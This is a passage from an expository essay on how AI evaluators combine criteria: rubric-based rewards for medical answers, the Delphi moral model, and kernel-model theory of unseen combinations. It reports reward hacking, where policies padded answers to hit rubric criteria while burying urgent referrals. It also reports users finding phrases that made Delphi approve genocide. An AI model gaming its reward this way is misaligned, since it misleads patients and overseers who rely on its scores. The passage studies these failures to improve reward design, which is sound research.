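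Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but lowered appropriateness by 28.1, so a developer who looked only at coverage would have reported an improvement. One test question was only "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The first requires a referral that is urgent enough without being alarmist, and that the parent can find without reading through a lot of other text. The second requires the model to find out what it needs to know about the baby or give advice for each likely situation. The ProRubric policy met both criteria in 5,277 characters. In another case, the policy trained on the sum first mentioned calling 911 after 2,165 characters.

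DeepSeek's grades agree with physicians' marks nearly as well as physicians agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect), though the gap is wider for complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). The researchers also had two judges compare pairs of answers without a rubric. DeepSeek chose the original model's medical answers in 66% of the comparisons with a consistent winner, and GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, chose them in 94%. The physicians' list is therefore unlikely to explain the fall in appropriateness.

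### Why a sum rewards the easy criteria

When a score is the sum of points for separate criteria, meeting a criterion adds the same amount however hard it was to meet. One training question comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points. A response earns 10 points for listing the warning signs that call for urgent care, and 8 for repeating the patient's statement that the pain came on after a car accident. A small model can always repeat the question but cannot reliably work out which warning signs matter, so training it to raise its score will teach it the repetition first.

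Grouping changes this because it makes the value of one criterion depend on the others. Meeting only one of two grouped criteria scores nothing, so the group's whole value comes from the interaction between them. Suppose a group has five equally weighted criteria, and the policy meets each of the first four half the time, independently. Meeting the fifth then completes the group only one time in 16. Completing the group scores the weight of all five criteria, so the average gain is 5/16, or about 31%, of what the fifth criterion would add to a sum. If the policy meets each of the other four 90% of the time, the gain is more than three times what the criterion would add to a sum. Grouping therefore rewards the policy less for meeting scattered criteria and more for finishing groups it has nearly completed.

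The researchers checked these incentives before any training. They took the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases, made one change at a time, and recorded how the reward moved on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Change to the answer | Sum | Grouped | ProRubric | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
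| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

When the criterion scores are summed, an answer can lose its most important recommendation, mention one more medical term and score higher than before. The extra term raises the overall score much less, and a needless test lowers it. But deleting the key recommendation lowers the overall score by only 1.2 points, about as much as rewording the answer changes it, so the judge did not treat the omission as a serious fault even when it read the whole answer.

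The researchers altered only one thing at a time, so these changes don't directly test for interactions. They never compared the gain from naming an item in answers that included the key advice with the gain in answers that left it out.

### Length, weights and the distance from the original model

The policy trained on the sum wrote answers averaging 11,700 characters, about four times as long as the original model's. Their length may have contributed to their low appropriateness, but shortening alone evidently does not fix an answer with the wrong contents. When the researchers halved the maximum length, the answers became 42% shorter, averaging 6,800 characters, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. ProRubric's answers were more appropriate even though they were longer, averaging 9,800 characters.

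Length made a larger difference when the developers of a 31-billion-parameter medical model tried both kinds of reward. After 200 training steps, the model trained on the sum scored 56.2 on a difficult part of HealthBench, against 50.5 for the model trained on the overall score, but its answers were about twice as long. When the developers deducted points for every character beyond 2,000, its result fell to 3.8 and the other model's to 31.9. At that stage of training, the model trained on the sum met 90% of the positive criteria in its training rubrics, compared with 73% for the other. The developers, who chose the overall score, suggested that a judge stops raising its overall score once further details no longer change its assessment of the answer, while a sum keeps rising with each additional criterion met.

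If that explanation is right, the interaction in this case is removable, and the overall score's advantage doesn't require an understanding of how the criteria depend on one another. A program could also remove the reward for padding by adding up the points and passing the total through a curve that flattens near the top.

Reweighting the criteria did not help either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no credit for formatting or duplicates, and deducted points for needless tests, but appropriateness was 25.3, slightly lower than with the original weights. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that even equally weighted criteria have unequal influence when a judge's scores separate good answers from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others. Another remedy that still adds up criterion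 scores, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), leaves out criteria at random during training.

The researchers also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's answers become less like the original model's. Weak penalties left appropriateness between 25.8 and 27.9 and reduced coverage. The strongest penalty raised appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage was 28.4, less than two points above the original model's. The researchers conclude that the penalty works only by stopping the policy from learning. That is roughly true, although a developer who cared mainly about appropriateness might still choose the policy trained with the strongest penalty over any in the first table. ProRubric with a moderate penalty reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, so the two remedies can work together. Under the strongest penalty, ProRubric's lead over the sum shrank to 4.3 points, below the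 5-point threshold the researchers had set in advance.

In one control, the researchers trained the model to imitate answers supplied with the dataset, each the best of six by rubric score, rather than optimising it for a high score. It reached 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the original model, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Picking the best of six answers with a rubric is a very mild form of optimisation, and it did no visible harm. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of optimisation strength, because the result of imitation also depends on who wrote the answers.

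### How much one overall score repairs

For the smaller model, training on the overall score recovered 10.7 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost by training on the sum, or 38%. The model was still 17.4 points less appropriate than before rubric training. However, it had gained 8.3 points of coverage, and the original model's cautious answers had left out most of what the detailed criteria required. The larger model recovered a little over half of its loss. Its appropriateness was 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training on the sum and 47.6 after training on the overall score.

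How much appropriateness recovers under the overall score also depends on which model grades the answers. Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, scored appropriateness at 78.0 for the original smaller model, 69.8 after training on the sum and 77.8 after training on the overall score, an almost complete recovery. GPT-5.6-luna gave 33.7, 14.4 and 21.6, a recovery of 37%. Related judges probably make similar mistakes, and a policy trained against one of them learns to exploit those mistakes. A developer who checked the result with another model from the same family might have concluded that the problem was solved.

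None of the revised rewards stopped the decline. In a second set of runs, the researchers measured appropriateness every 50 steps. With the summed reward, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. With ProRubric, it was still 50.3 at step 50 but ended at 35.3. ProRubric prevents strengths from offsetting faults within a group of criteria, but it still adds the group scores together. In the car-accident rubric, the group about recognising an emergency is worth 59 of the 233 points, so an answer that fails it but satisfies the other three groups earns 75% of the maximum.

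Training on the overall score helped least in science. To compare subjects, the researchers graded answers on four general criteria, such as whether the answer deals with the main request first and whether it includes only useful material. Training on the sum lowered these grades by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, and raised them by 16.0 in writing. Training on the overall score beat training on the sum by 5 to 6 points in dialogue, but in science the gains in three runs were only 3.2, 1.8 and 0.5. ProRubric gained 7.5 in science.

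Science rubrics require substantial steps, such as deriving a threshold energy, so naming a topic rarely satisfies them. In 195 of 300 science answers, naming an item left the summed score unchanged. But unrequested correct material still raised the reward by 10.8 points, which gave the policy an incentive to keep elaborating. The researchers think that a long list of demanding criteria gives the judge too much to weigh at once, and that rewriting the list as a few coherent requirements makes judging easier.

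The judges without a rubric also disagreed most sharply on science. Both evaluated whole answers under the same instructions, but DeepSeek preferred the original model's answers to those of the policy trained on the sum in only 1% of the comparisons with a consistent winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 90%. The trained policy's answers were more complete and less focused, and the two judges disagreed about whether the extra material was worth its length. A judge that evaluates the whole answer may still not weigh completeness against focus as a patient or a physician would.

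The overall scorer in these experiments was a language model with a list of criteria in its prompt, and it had not been trained on physicians' choices between complete answers. Its scores reflect its general training, the criteria and the instruction to give a number from 1 to 10, so the results do not directly measure what a reward model would learn from such choices. A reward model might learn to give an otherwise good answer a low score for burying a referral. It might also learn to score long answers higher, if the people who compared answers preferred long ones. Research on image generators has compared trained preference models with scorers of separate parts.

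### Criteria that nobody wrote

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had reported a similar reversal four months earlier and explained it differently. They argued that a judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward bad answers, because the rubric omits important faults. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with a fairly accurate judge, then had three leading models compare its answers with the original model's. The three preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it.

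When graded on seven-point scales without the rubric, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues then classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the total weight was for containing something, while only 8.6% was for being correct or free of some fault. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of criteria for containing something that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell slightly. The researchers call this evidence correlational, and they trained each configuration only once.

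The grouped reward in the later experiments is the best evidence that missing criteria do not fully explain the loss in appropriateness. It used only the original criteria, word for word, and still recovered 8.9 points, or 32% of the loss. The overall score is weaker evidence because it penalized needless tests that no criterion forbade. Some of its advantage may therefore come from catching faults that a longer list of criteria could also have caught.

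Missing criteria nevertheless account for a good deal of the failure. The researchers added one general criterion to every rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person who asked. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the sum, about as much as grouping had achieved, and from 36.7 to 44.1 under the overall score. They left the criterion out of their own method because it is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria. The two repairs are almost independent, since the criterion adds 8.2 points to the sum and 7.4 to the overall score. With both, the policy is still 10 points below the original model.

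The two explanations also overlap. "The referral is not buried" can count as a missing criterion, but it describes how the referral relates to the rest of the answer, so it is also an interaction added to the list by hand. The new item "an A with a B" in the shopping problem was also an interaction added this way.

### Gates and graphs

Some rubric rewards account for known dependencies between criteria, even though the judge still checks each criterion separately. The simplest method is a gate, which withholds the reward when an answer fails on essential criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an answer zero reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them, however many other criteria it meets. The tasks involve questions about images, but the purpose is the same as in medicine, which is to prevent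 extra details from making up for a critical failure.

A gate depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its mistakes are independent, it will fail a perfect answer on at least one of ten essential criteria about 40% of the time. Judges also give credit wrongly. Mahmoud and colleagues analysed 53,447 cases in which training judges had done this, and the most common mistake, at 33%, was to pass a criterion with several requirements when the answer had met only some of them. Requiring an answer to meet every criterion in a group turns the group into a criterion of that kind. Strictness also did not seem to be what made ProRubric work, since a version that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3 on appropriateness, against 36.8 for the strict version.

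Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, use a softer rule. Before training, a language model draws a graph for each rubric that shows which criteria depend on which. Using evidence well, for example, should earn little if the facts are wrong. If the judge's score for a criterion is *p*, and *q* is the estimated probability that its prerequisite holds, the criterion counts as

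p × (q + (1 − q)λ)

where λ is the share of the credit that survives when the prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for criteria that apply only under a certain condition. Suppose that the judge gives an answer 0.9 for its use of evidence and 0.1 for the accuracy of its facts, and that accuracy is a strong prerequisite. The evidence then counts for 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. A sum would count the full 0.9, and a strict gate would count nothing.

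On 500 HealthBench cases, policies trained with this rule scored 62.9, compared with 56.7 for the plain sum and 54.6 for strict gates on the same graph. Lv and colleagues think the gates did worse than the sum because the judge's scores are uncertain and a gate discards credit an answer deserved. Connecting the criteria at random gave 55.8, so the benefit came from the particular dependencies, not just from having a graph. HealthBench scores add up criteria, but people also compared 250 pairs of answers blind. They preferred those from the graph method in 73% of the comparisons that were not ties.

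The graph covers only some kinds of interaction. A failed prerequisite can shrink another criterion's contribution but cannot change its sign, so a single link cannot make clear working count against an answer that recommends a dangerous dose. Lv and colleagues also exclude criteria that can substitute for one another, and their method cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

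## Delphi's moral judgments of combined situations

Delphi, a moral evaluator that the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, learned directly from people's verdicts, whereas the judges in the medical experiments worked from general training and a list of criteria. A user typed in a situation, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi returned a class (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase, in this case "it's bad". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues described how they built it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and published a revised account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

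Delphi processes the complete description before producing a verdict, so it evaluates whole outcomes, and its design doesn't require it to add up scores for separate parts. Its inputs are also short enough that anyone can change one phrase and see how this affects the verdict.

### Where the verdicts came from

Delphi is a language model with 11 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues started with a model already trained on general text and common-sense questions, then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments from four existing datasets. Most of the people who supplied the judgments were educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Many of the situations came from an advice column and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

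The figure of 1.7 million overstates how many separate judgments people made, because Jiang and colleagues turned each item into several entries. One story, in which Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags, became six entries, all labeled "it's fine". They describe the action alone, the action after he has failed a big test, and the action after the test with the aim of releasing his frustration, each as a statement and as a question.

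Entries like these can teach a network to give the same verdict to many wordings. They contain no examples of interaction, because the added context doesn't change the answer. Delphi must have learned how context changes a verdict from other material, such as short actions that include their circumstances ("running the blender at 5am"), and from its earlier training on text.

### The bear and the telephone

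In the best-known example, Delphi classifies "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong. The purpose evidently matters, but these three verdicts don't prove that Delphi does more than add up scores for the parts. If killing a bear scores −1, saving a child +2 and pleasing a child +0.5, the totals are −1, +1 and −0.5. Counting any negative total as wrong then reproduces all three verdicts.

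Adding up separate scores can also account for some changes in quantity. *Can Artificial Intelligence Learn Morality?* reports that when the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked Delphi about killing one person to save another, the answer was that he shouldn't. When he asked about killing one to save 100, the answer was that he should. A sum could produce both answers by giving more points when more lives are saved.

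Scoring parts separately can fail when each part must keep the same score in other sentences. It would fail if Delphi also judged that leaving a bear alone is okay but that leaving it alone while it attacks a child is wrong. Danger to the child would then have to raise the total for killing the bear and lower the total for leaving it alone, which a single fixed score can't do. Keeling's two switches follow the same pattern.

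Delphi's published verdicts include a complete set of four with this pattern, about ignoring phone calls:

| Call ignored | During working hours | Outside working hours |
|---|---|---|
| From a friend | Okay | Rude |
| From the boss | Wrong | Okay |

As with the switches, no fixed scores for callers and times can reproduce these verdicts, because the two acceptable cases have the same combined total as the two unacceptable ones.

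The phone calls therefore show that Delphi can represent a reversal. In a harder example, Delphi judges that speaking loudly in a library is rude, that doing so because the library is on fire is okay, and that doing so "because you lied to others that the library is on fire" is rude. A scorer that added a fixed bonus for any mention of a fire would get the last case wrong. But the researchers chose which examples to print, so these cases can't show how often Delphi gets such combinations right.

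### Agreement on new situations

On held-out examples from the Norm Bank, a majority of three crowdworkers judged Delphi's answers plausible 92.8% of the time. This figure averages Delphi's scores on two tests of 1,000 examples each, 91.2% for described situations and 94.3% for moral statements that it had to accept or reject. A stricter measure for the situations sorted answers into three classes and required Delphi's class to match the original label. Delphi scored 80.4% on this measure, while always choosing the most common class would have scored 40.6%.

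GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model when Delphi appeared, scored 60.2% with no examples in its prompt and 82.8% with 30. Jiang and colleagues later tested GPT-4, which scored 79.5% with no examples. They conclude that general training does not fully equip a model to predict moral judgments. The comparison favours Delphi, however, because it had trained on more than a million examples labelled by the same conventions as the test.

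Another experiment bears more directly on combinations. Jiang and colleagues trained a smaller model only on simple situations, which make up about 7% of the Norm Bank. They trained a second copy on a random 1% of the data, which mixed simple and compound situations. The first model reached 87.1% accuracy and the second reached 89.7%, so the second made about a fifth fewer errors with one-seventh as much training data.

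Examples of compound situations evidently help, possibly because the model learns how the parts interact. But the second model had also seen far more sentences of the kind that filled the test, and practice with longer sentences might account for the whole gain. The researchers also classed a situation as compound if it contained a word from a list of prepositions, conjunctions and adverbs. This makes "killing a bear" simple and "sitting on a chair" compound, even though the chair makes no moral difference.

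A model whose moral training included almost no compound situations was still right 87.1% of the time. Either it had learned how context works from its earlier training on text, or one part determines the verdict in most everyday situations and interactions between parts seldom matter. If the second explanation is right, high overall accuracy is weak evidence that the model can handle interactions.

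For a harder test, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by starting from simple actions and adding or changing the context. Delphi judged 88.7% of them correctly. GPT-3 scored 75.4% with three examples in its prompt and 72.6% with 30. The researchers report Delphi's lead over the weaker GPT-3 result, which is 16.1 points. Its lead over the stronger one is 13.3 points. GPT-3 tended to keep its first verdict as the context grew. For example, it disapproved of mowing the lawn at night even for someone who lives in the middle of nowhere.

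The 2025 paper also reports that when the researchers added context to a simple situation, Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction as people's in 100% of cases. Both the direction and the size of the change matched in 74.5% of cases. Accuracy could still be 88.7% because a verdict can move in the right direction and end up in the wrong class.

Adding up separate scores for each part could also produce perfect agreement on direction if each piece of context always pushed the same way, so this agreement is not strong evidence of interactions. Being drunk, for example, makes nearly any action worse, and having permission makes nearly any action better. Only context that pushes in opposite directions, as working hours do for a friend's call and the boss's, can show that Delphi is doing more than adding, and the overall figures combine such context with the rest. The 259 sentences were new,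 but Delphi may well have trained on others about bosses and working hours, so the combinations were not necessarily unseen.

### Phrases that excused anything

Members of the public soon found combinations that Delphi got badly wrong. In the most widely reported example, Delphi answered "you should" to the query "Should I commit genocide if it makes everybody happy?" IFLScience attributes the example to Vox, while the student newspaper PSU Vanguard attributes it to James Vincent of The Verge. According to The Verge's own report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, adding "if it makes everyone happy" to any immoral act, including genocide, got Delphi to approve it.

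Other phrases also changed Delphi's judgments. TechRadar's *AI chatbot justifies sacrificing colonists to create a biological weapon* reported in October 2021 that Delphi would approve of grave wrongs if they created jobs or wealth. Jiang and colleagues confirm the pattern. Delphi judged "performing genocide" to be wrong, but judged performing genocide "if it creates jobs" to be okay.

The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, reports that Delphi's developers added a disclaimer to the website within days, and then three boxes that users had to tick before asking anything. Dazed, which mentions three updates since the launch, asked a later version the original genocide question and got the answer "It's wrong".

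In these cases Delphi behaved much as if it scored each part separately and chose the points badly. Creating jobs and making people happy usually accompany harmless actions, and mentioning them won Delphi's approval whatever action came first. Jiang and colleagues give a similar diagnosis and also note that the Norm Bank contains too few trade-offs such as "mass genocide for greater good", which people who write to advice columns don't ask about.

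A sum could avoid this particular mistake by giving genocide an enormous negative score. But training on the three classes does little to produce such a score, because talking loudly in a library and committing genocide are both labeled "bad". The short phrases distinguish "rude" from "wrong", which helps a little. To learn how much good would excuse a wrong, a network needs examples that combine the two, and the data had almost none for the most serious wrongs.

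Delphi also changed its verdicts over differences that should not have mattered. Its verdict on killing a bear stayed the same for "a cute bear" but changed for "an ugly bear". It judged torturing a cat cruel "in secret" and bad "behind other people", but okay "if others don't see it". It judged practising the drums okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. Nautilus found that Delphi judged "becoming a robot" bad and "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. An evaluator flexible enough to learn that context changes a verdict can also learn changes that no person would recognise.

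The public sent Delphi more than four million queries, and many users were in effect searching for inputs that it overrated. Futurism's reporter, in an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found it easy to get almost any verdict by adjusting the phrasing. A policy trained to describe its plans in ways that Delphi rated highly could find the same phrases, and training would then reward it for adding them to every description.

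A weaker search did not cause this damage. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to guide a small language model that wrote five-sentence stories. At each step the model proposed five next sentences, and Delphi's scores determined which to keep. Human raters gave the stories 64.2 for their effects on the characters, compared with 51.0 when a program picked the most positive-sounding sentence instead. The quality of the language was almost the same. With only five ordinary sentences at each step, the search had little chance of finding one that Delphi badly overrated.

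### Prejudice and missing knowledge

Delphi labeled genocide as wrong and gave a bad answer only when a phrase describing a benefit was added. It gave other offensive answers without any added phrase. An early version of the website let users compare two situations, and IFLScience reports that Delphi rated being white as more acceptable than being Black. A better way of combining parts would not correct answers like that one.

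To measure bias in Delphi, Jiang and colleagues paired 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any failure to affirm a right as evidence of bias. Delphi failed to affirm 1.3% of all the statements and 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the failures may therefore have reflected who has these rights in practice rather than a judgment about who should have them.

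Bias can take the form of an interaction. If Delphi affirms a right for most groups but denies it to homeless people, its verdict depends on the combination of group and right. An evaluator that can learn interactions can learn prejudiced ones from its labels and training text.

Delphi can also miss interactions that its annotators didn't know about. It judged greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, but it judged eating with the left hand "normal" even in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider the practice unclean. More labels from the same annotators might have taught Delphi that creating jobs does not excuse genocide, but they would have been much less likely to teach it how people in Sri Lanka view eating with the left hand.

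The researchers collected more labels by asking annotators to correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 queries from the public website, most of them about gender, race or other social identities. The retrained model, Delphi+, failed to affirm rights in 0.7% of cases, or 0.1% when the statements used "should have". Its accuracy on the Norm Bank was about the same as Delphi's.

### Objections to the whole enterprise

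Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that greater accuracy would not make a system like Delphi acceptable. An earlier version of their critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), calls the general enterprise "deeply flawed". They also object that the training labels mix morality with medicine, religion and politics. For example, Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", which is sensible health advice but hardly a moral judgment.

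They also object that a line of text leaves out most of a situation. In one experiment they cite, people chose differently when they acted out a moral dilemma in virtual reality than when they read about it. Nobody can list in advance which details a verdict will depend on. The verdict on "mowing the lawn late at night", for example, depends on neighbours whom the description doesn't mention.

Talat and colleagues mainly object that morality cannot be found by averaging opinions. A crowd's average guess at an ox's weight can come very close because the ox has a true weight, but average moral opinion has no such check, and past majorities accepted slavery. They hold that societies correct such views through argument, and that a model can neither take part in that argument nor be held responsible for it. They add that a system that outputs moral verdicts prescribes behaviour, whatever its makers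 intend. If so, conflicting opinions are a defect in the training data, although Jiang and colleagues present the diversity of those opinions as a strength.

Combining people's verdicts can create a reversal that none of them holds. Suppose three people judge the four phone calls in the table. The first objects only to ignoring a friend outside working hours, the second objects only to ignoring the boss during working hours, and the third objects to ignoring any of the four calls. A sum with a threshold can reproduce each person's verdicts separately, but no such sum can reproduce their majority verdicts, which are the four in the table. An evaluator trained on the majority verdicts would correctly learn a pattern that matches none of the three people's views.

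Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes moral opinion without endorsing it. The World Values Survey has reported what people in different countries believe since 1981, and few would say it tells people what to believe. The researchers also argue that conflicting judgments can be a useful starting point. Moral philosophers routinely begin with contradictory intuitions and work towards consistent principles. Jiang and colleagues agree that nobody should use Delphi as a moral authority.

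The comparison with a survey is fair when researchers only study the model. The comparison is weaker when the model steers another system, as Delphi did with the stories, because its verdicts then determine what that system produces. An evaluator used as an optimiser's target is prescriptive in that practical sense, even if its designers meant it to be descriptive.

### Adding rules from above

Jiang and colleagues accept that a model trained on a crowd's judgments will absorb the crowd's prejudices. Their remedy comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 he proposed looking for principles in the judgments many people make about particular cases. By 1971 he had concluded that ethics must "work from both ends", with general principles also correcting the judgments.

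Delphi's developers built a trial version called Delphi-Hybrid. It breaks a sentence describing a situation into parts and rewords the sentence in several ways. It collects Delphi's verdicts on the original, the rewordings and the parts, and adds verdicts from rules based on ten principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". A program then searches for the largest set of verdicts that do not conflict, giving those on the whole sentence three times the weight of the others. The majority within that set decides the answer.

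When asked about mass genocide in pursuit of a greater good, the hybrid gives a positive verdict on the greater good, but negative verdicts based on the genocide and the rule against killing. Its final answer is negative. The hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi alone on a set of morally serious queries that were difficult for Delphi, but 2 points less accurate on ordinary examples from the Norm Bank.

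The hybrid thus repairs a whole-outcome evaluator partly by going back to judging the parts separately. This makes sense for genocide, which should determine the verdict whatever accompanies it. It is less suitable for the boss's phone call, where the verdict depends on how the parts combine, and this may be one reason the hybrid does worse on ordinary examples.

### Later models and the wording of the question

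General-purpose language models have improved greatly since Delphi, but *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that their moral verdicts could still depend on wording. The researchers compared several models with people on realistic dilemmas. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers asked whether to refrain from an action instead of whether to take it, although the choice was the same. People did not show this bias.

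Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of Large Language Models in Moral Judgements*, found that even relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's choice. They concluded that earlier findings about language models' moral preferences were unreliable.

Newer models have since surpassed the ones both studies used, so the error rates may not apply to the systems of late 2026. The studies also tested changes of label, which are simpler than interactions. A new label adds nothing to a situation, so if the verdict changes with it, at least one verdict must be wrong. But when new context changes a verdict, we need people's judgments of the same combination to know whether the change was a mistake. Cheung and colleagues traced the biases they found to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, since versions without that training did not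 show the biases in the same way.

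## What networks predict for unseen combinations

Delphi's verdicts on genocide and job creation suggest how a network handles combinations missing from its training data. But Delphi was trained on so much text before its moral training that nobody can list the combinations that text contained. In a controlled experiment, researchers can choose which combinations to include in the training data. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, paired such experiments with a mathematical theory. They proved that a simple kind of network can learn any interaction in its training data, but scores an unseen pair by adding separate values for the two parts.

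### Why similarity leads to addition

The theory concerns kernel models, which score a new input by multiplying each training example's weight by that example's similarity to the input and adding up the results. Training sets the weights, which can be positive or negative, but never changes the measure of similarity. Very wide neural networks behave almost like this when their internal features barely change during training. Pretrained networks also do so under some conditions during fine-tuning, which is how developers usually make reward models for chatbots.

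Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. A red circle is then equally similar to a blue circle and a red square. The model has no information that crimson resembles red, so it can generalize only by recombining parts.

Suppose the model has to score an unseen pair, A with B. Some training examples share A with the new outcome, some share B, and the rest share neither. The score is therefore a fixed amount, plus a contribution from the examples with A, plus a contribution from the examples with B. The contribution from A would be the same whatever accompanied it. A pair that does occur in the data gets one more contribution, from the example of the pair itself. If the fixed amount goes into the values for the parts, this gives:

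seen pair: f₁(A) + f₂(B) + f₁₂(A, B)

unseen pair: f₁(A) + f₂(B)

The term f₁₂ can take any value, so the model can learn even a reversal like the one in Keeling's two switches if all four cases are in the data. The score for an unseen pair has no such term. In the full theorem, which covers any number of parts, the score for a new outcome is a sum of values, one for each part and each combination of parts that the outcome shares with at least one training example.

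### A pair worth −4

Imagine two medicines that help separately and are dangerous together. An evaluator learns from patients who took neither, only A or only B:

| Medicines | True value | In the training data | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| A alone | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| B alone | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Both | −4 | No | 5 |

The interaction is −4 − 3 − 2 + 0 = −9, and the training data contain no evidence of it. The model fits every training case perfectly, so testing it on more patients of the same three kinds would reveal no error. An optimiser choosing among the four options picks both medicines, which is the worst option.

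A component-wise scorer fitted to these three cases would make the same mistake. The two evaluators differ only once somebody labels the pair. The whole-outcome evaluator can then learn f₁₂ = −9 and get all four cases right. The component-wise scorer's best fit gives 2.25 to taking neither medicine, 0.75 to A, −0.25 to B and −1.75 to both, so it now ranks taking neither highest. The ability to represent interactions helps a lot, but only for combinations that the data cover. This may be part of why compound examples improved Delphi's accuracy.

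The same rule can also underrate a pair. In the shopping problem, an evaluator that had never seen A with B would score the pair at 2 instead of 10. An optimiser seeks out overrated pairs, much as opponents of Go programs have steered games into positions that the programs misjudge. If people then label what the optimiser produces, as Christiano and colleagues' contractors did, they can correct those scores. But the optimiser may never produce an underrated pair, in which case nobody would correct its score.

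Evaluators of this kind are equally prone to misjudge reversals. Suppose one had been trained on three of the four phone calls that Delphi judged, but not on a call from the boss outside working hours. Ignoring the boss during working hours is wrong, and so is ignoring a friend outside them. The evaluator would add the two faults together and rate ignoring the boss outside working hours as worse than either, although people consider it fine.

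### Three parts, with every relevant pair seen

With three parts, a new combination can contain pairs that the model has already seen. Suppose the example also includes a vitamin, C, which is worth 1 and interacts with neither medicine, and the training data covers every combination except all three together. The data now includes A with B at −4, A with C at 4 and B with C at 3. If the model assigns value only to single parts and pairs, it scores all three together at −4 + 4 + 3 − 3 − 2 − 1 = −3, which is correct. Adding the values of the single parts alone would give 6.

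Lippl and Stachenfeld's main three-part example is context dependence, in which one part determines which of the other two matters. Letters can illustrate it. Suppose a condolence letter is good if it is warm and a letter about tax is good if it is accurate, and the training data contain no letter that is both cold and accurate:

| Style | Condolence letter | Tax letter |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and accurate | Good | Good |
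| Warm and inaccurate | Good | Bad |
| Cold and inaccurate | Bad | Bad |
| Cold and accurate (unseen) | Bad | Good |

Adding separate points for purpose, warmth and accuracy cannot reproduce this table, because warmth has to count in one column and not in the other. A kernel model can reproduce it by assigning values to pairs of features. It adds points for warmth in a condolence letter and accuracy in a tax letter, and subtracts points for coldness in a condolence letter and inaccuracy in a tax letter. All of these pairs occur in the first three rows, so the model can apply the same values to the fourth.

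The method fails if one of the required pairs is missing. Suppose the data also include sympathy cards, all of them warm. A person would apply the rule for condolence letters and mark down a cold card. The kernel model has no value for coldness in a sympathy card and cannot infer one from condolence letters, because it treats the two kinds of message as unrelated.

### Memorisation leak

The prediction of 5 for the two medicines assumes that the model attributes as much value as possible to each medicine separately. Training usually spreads the value more widely because, among the weights that fit the data, it tends to find those with the smallest sum of squares. For example, two weights of 1.5 supply a value of 3 with a sum of squares of 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5, while a single weight of 3 gives 9. The value of taking A alone is therefore split between A and the specific combination "A without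 B". The share assigned to that combination doesn't help predict the value of taking A with B. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

Its size depends on how much of the network's internal representation is devoted to single parts. Let S be the share for each of the two parts, which leaves 1 − 2S for their combination. If inputs with nothing in common have zero similarity, solving the kernel equations for the medicines gives

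score of both = 5S / (1 − 2S²)

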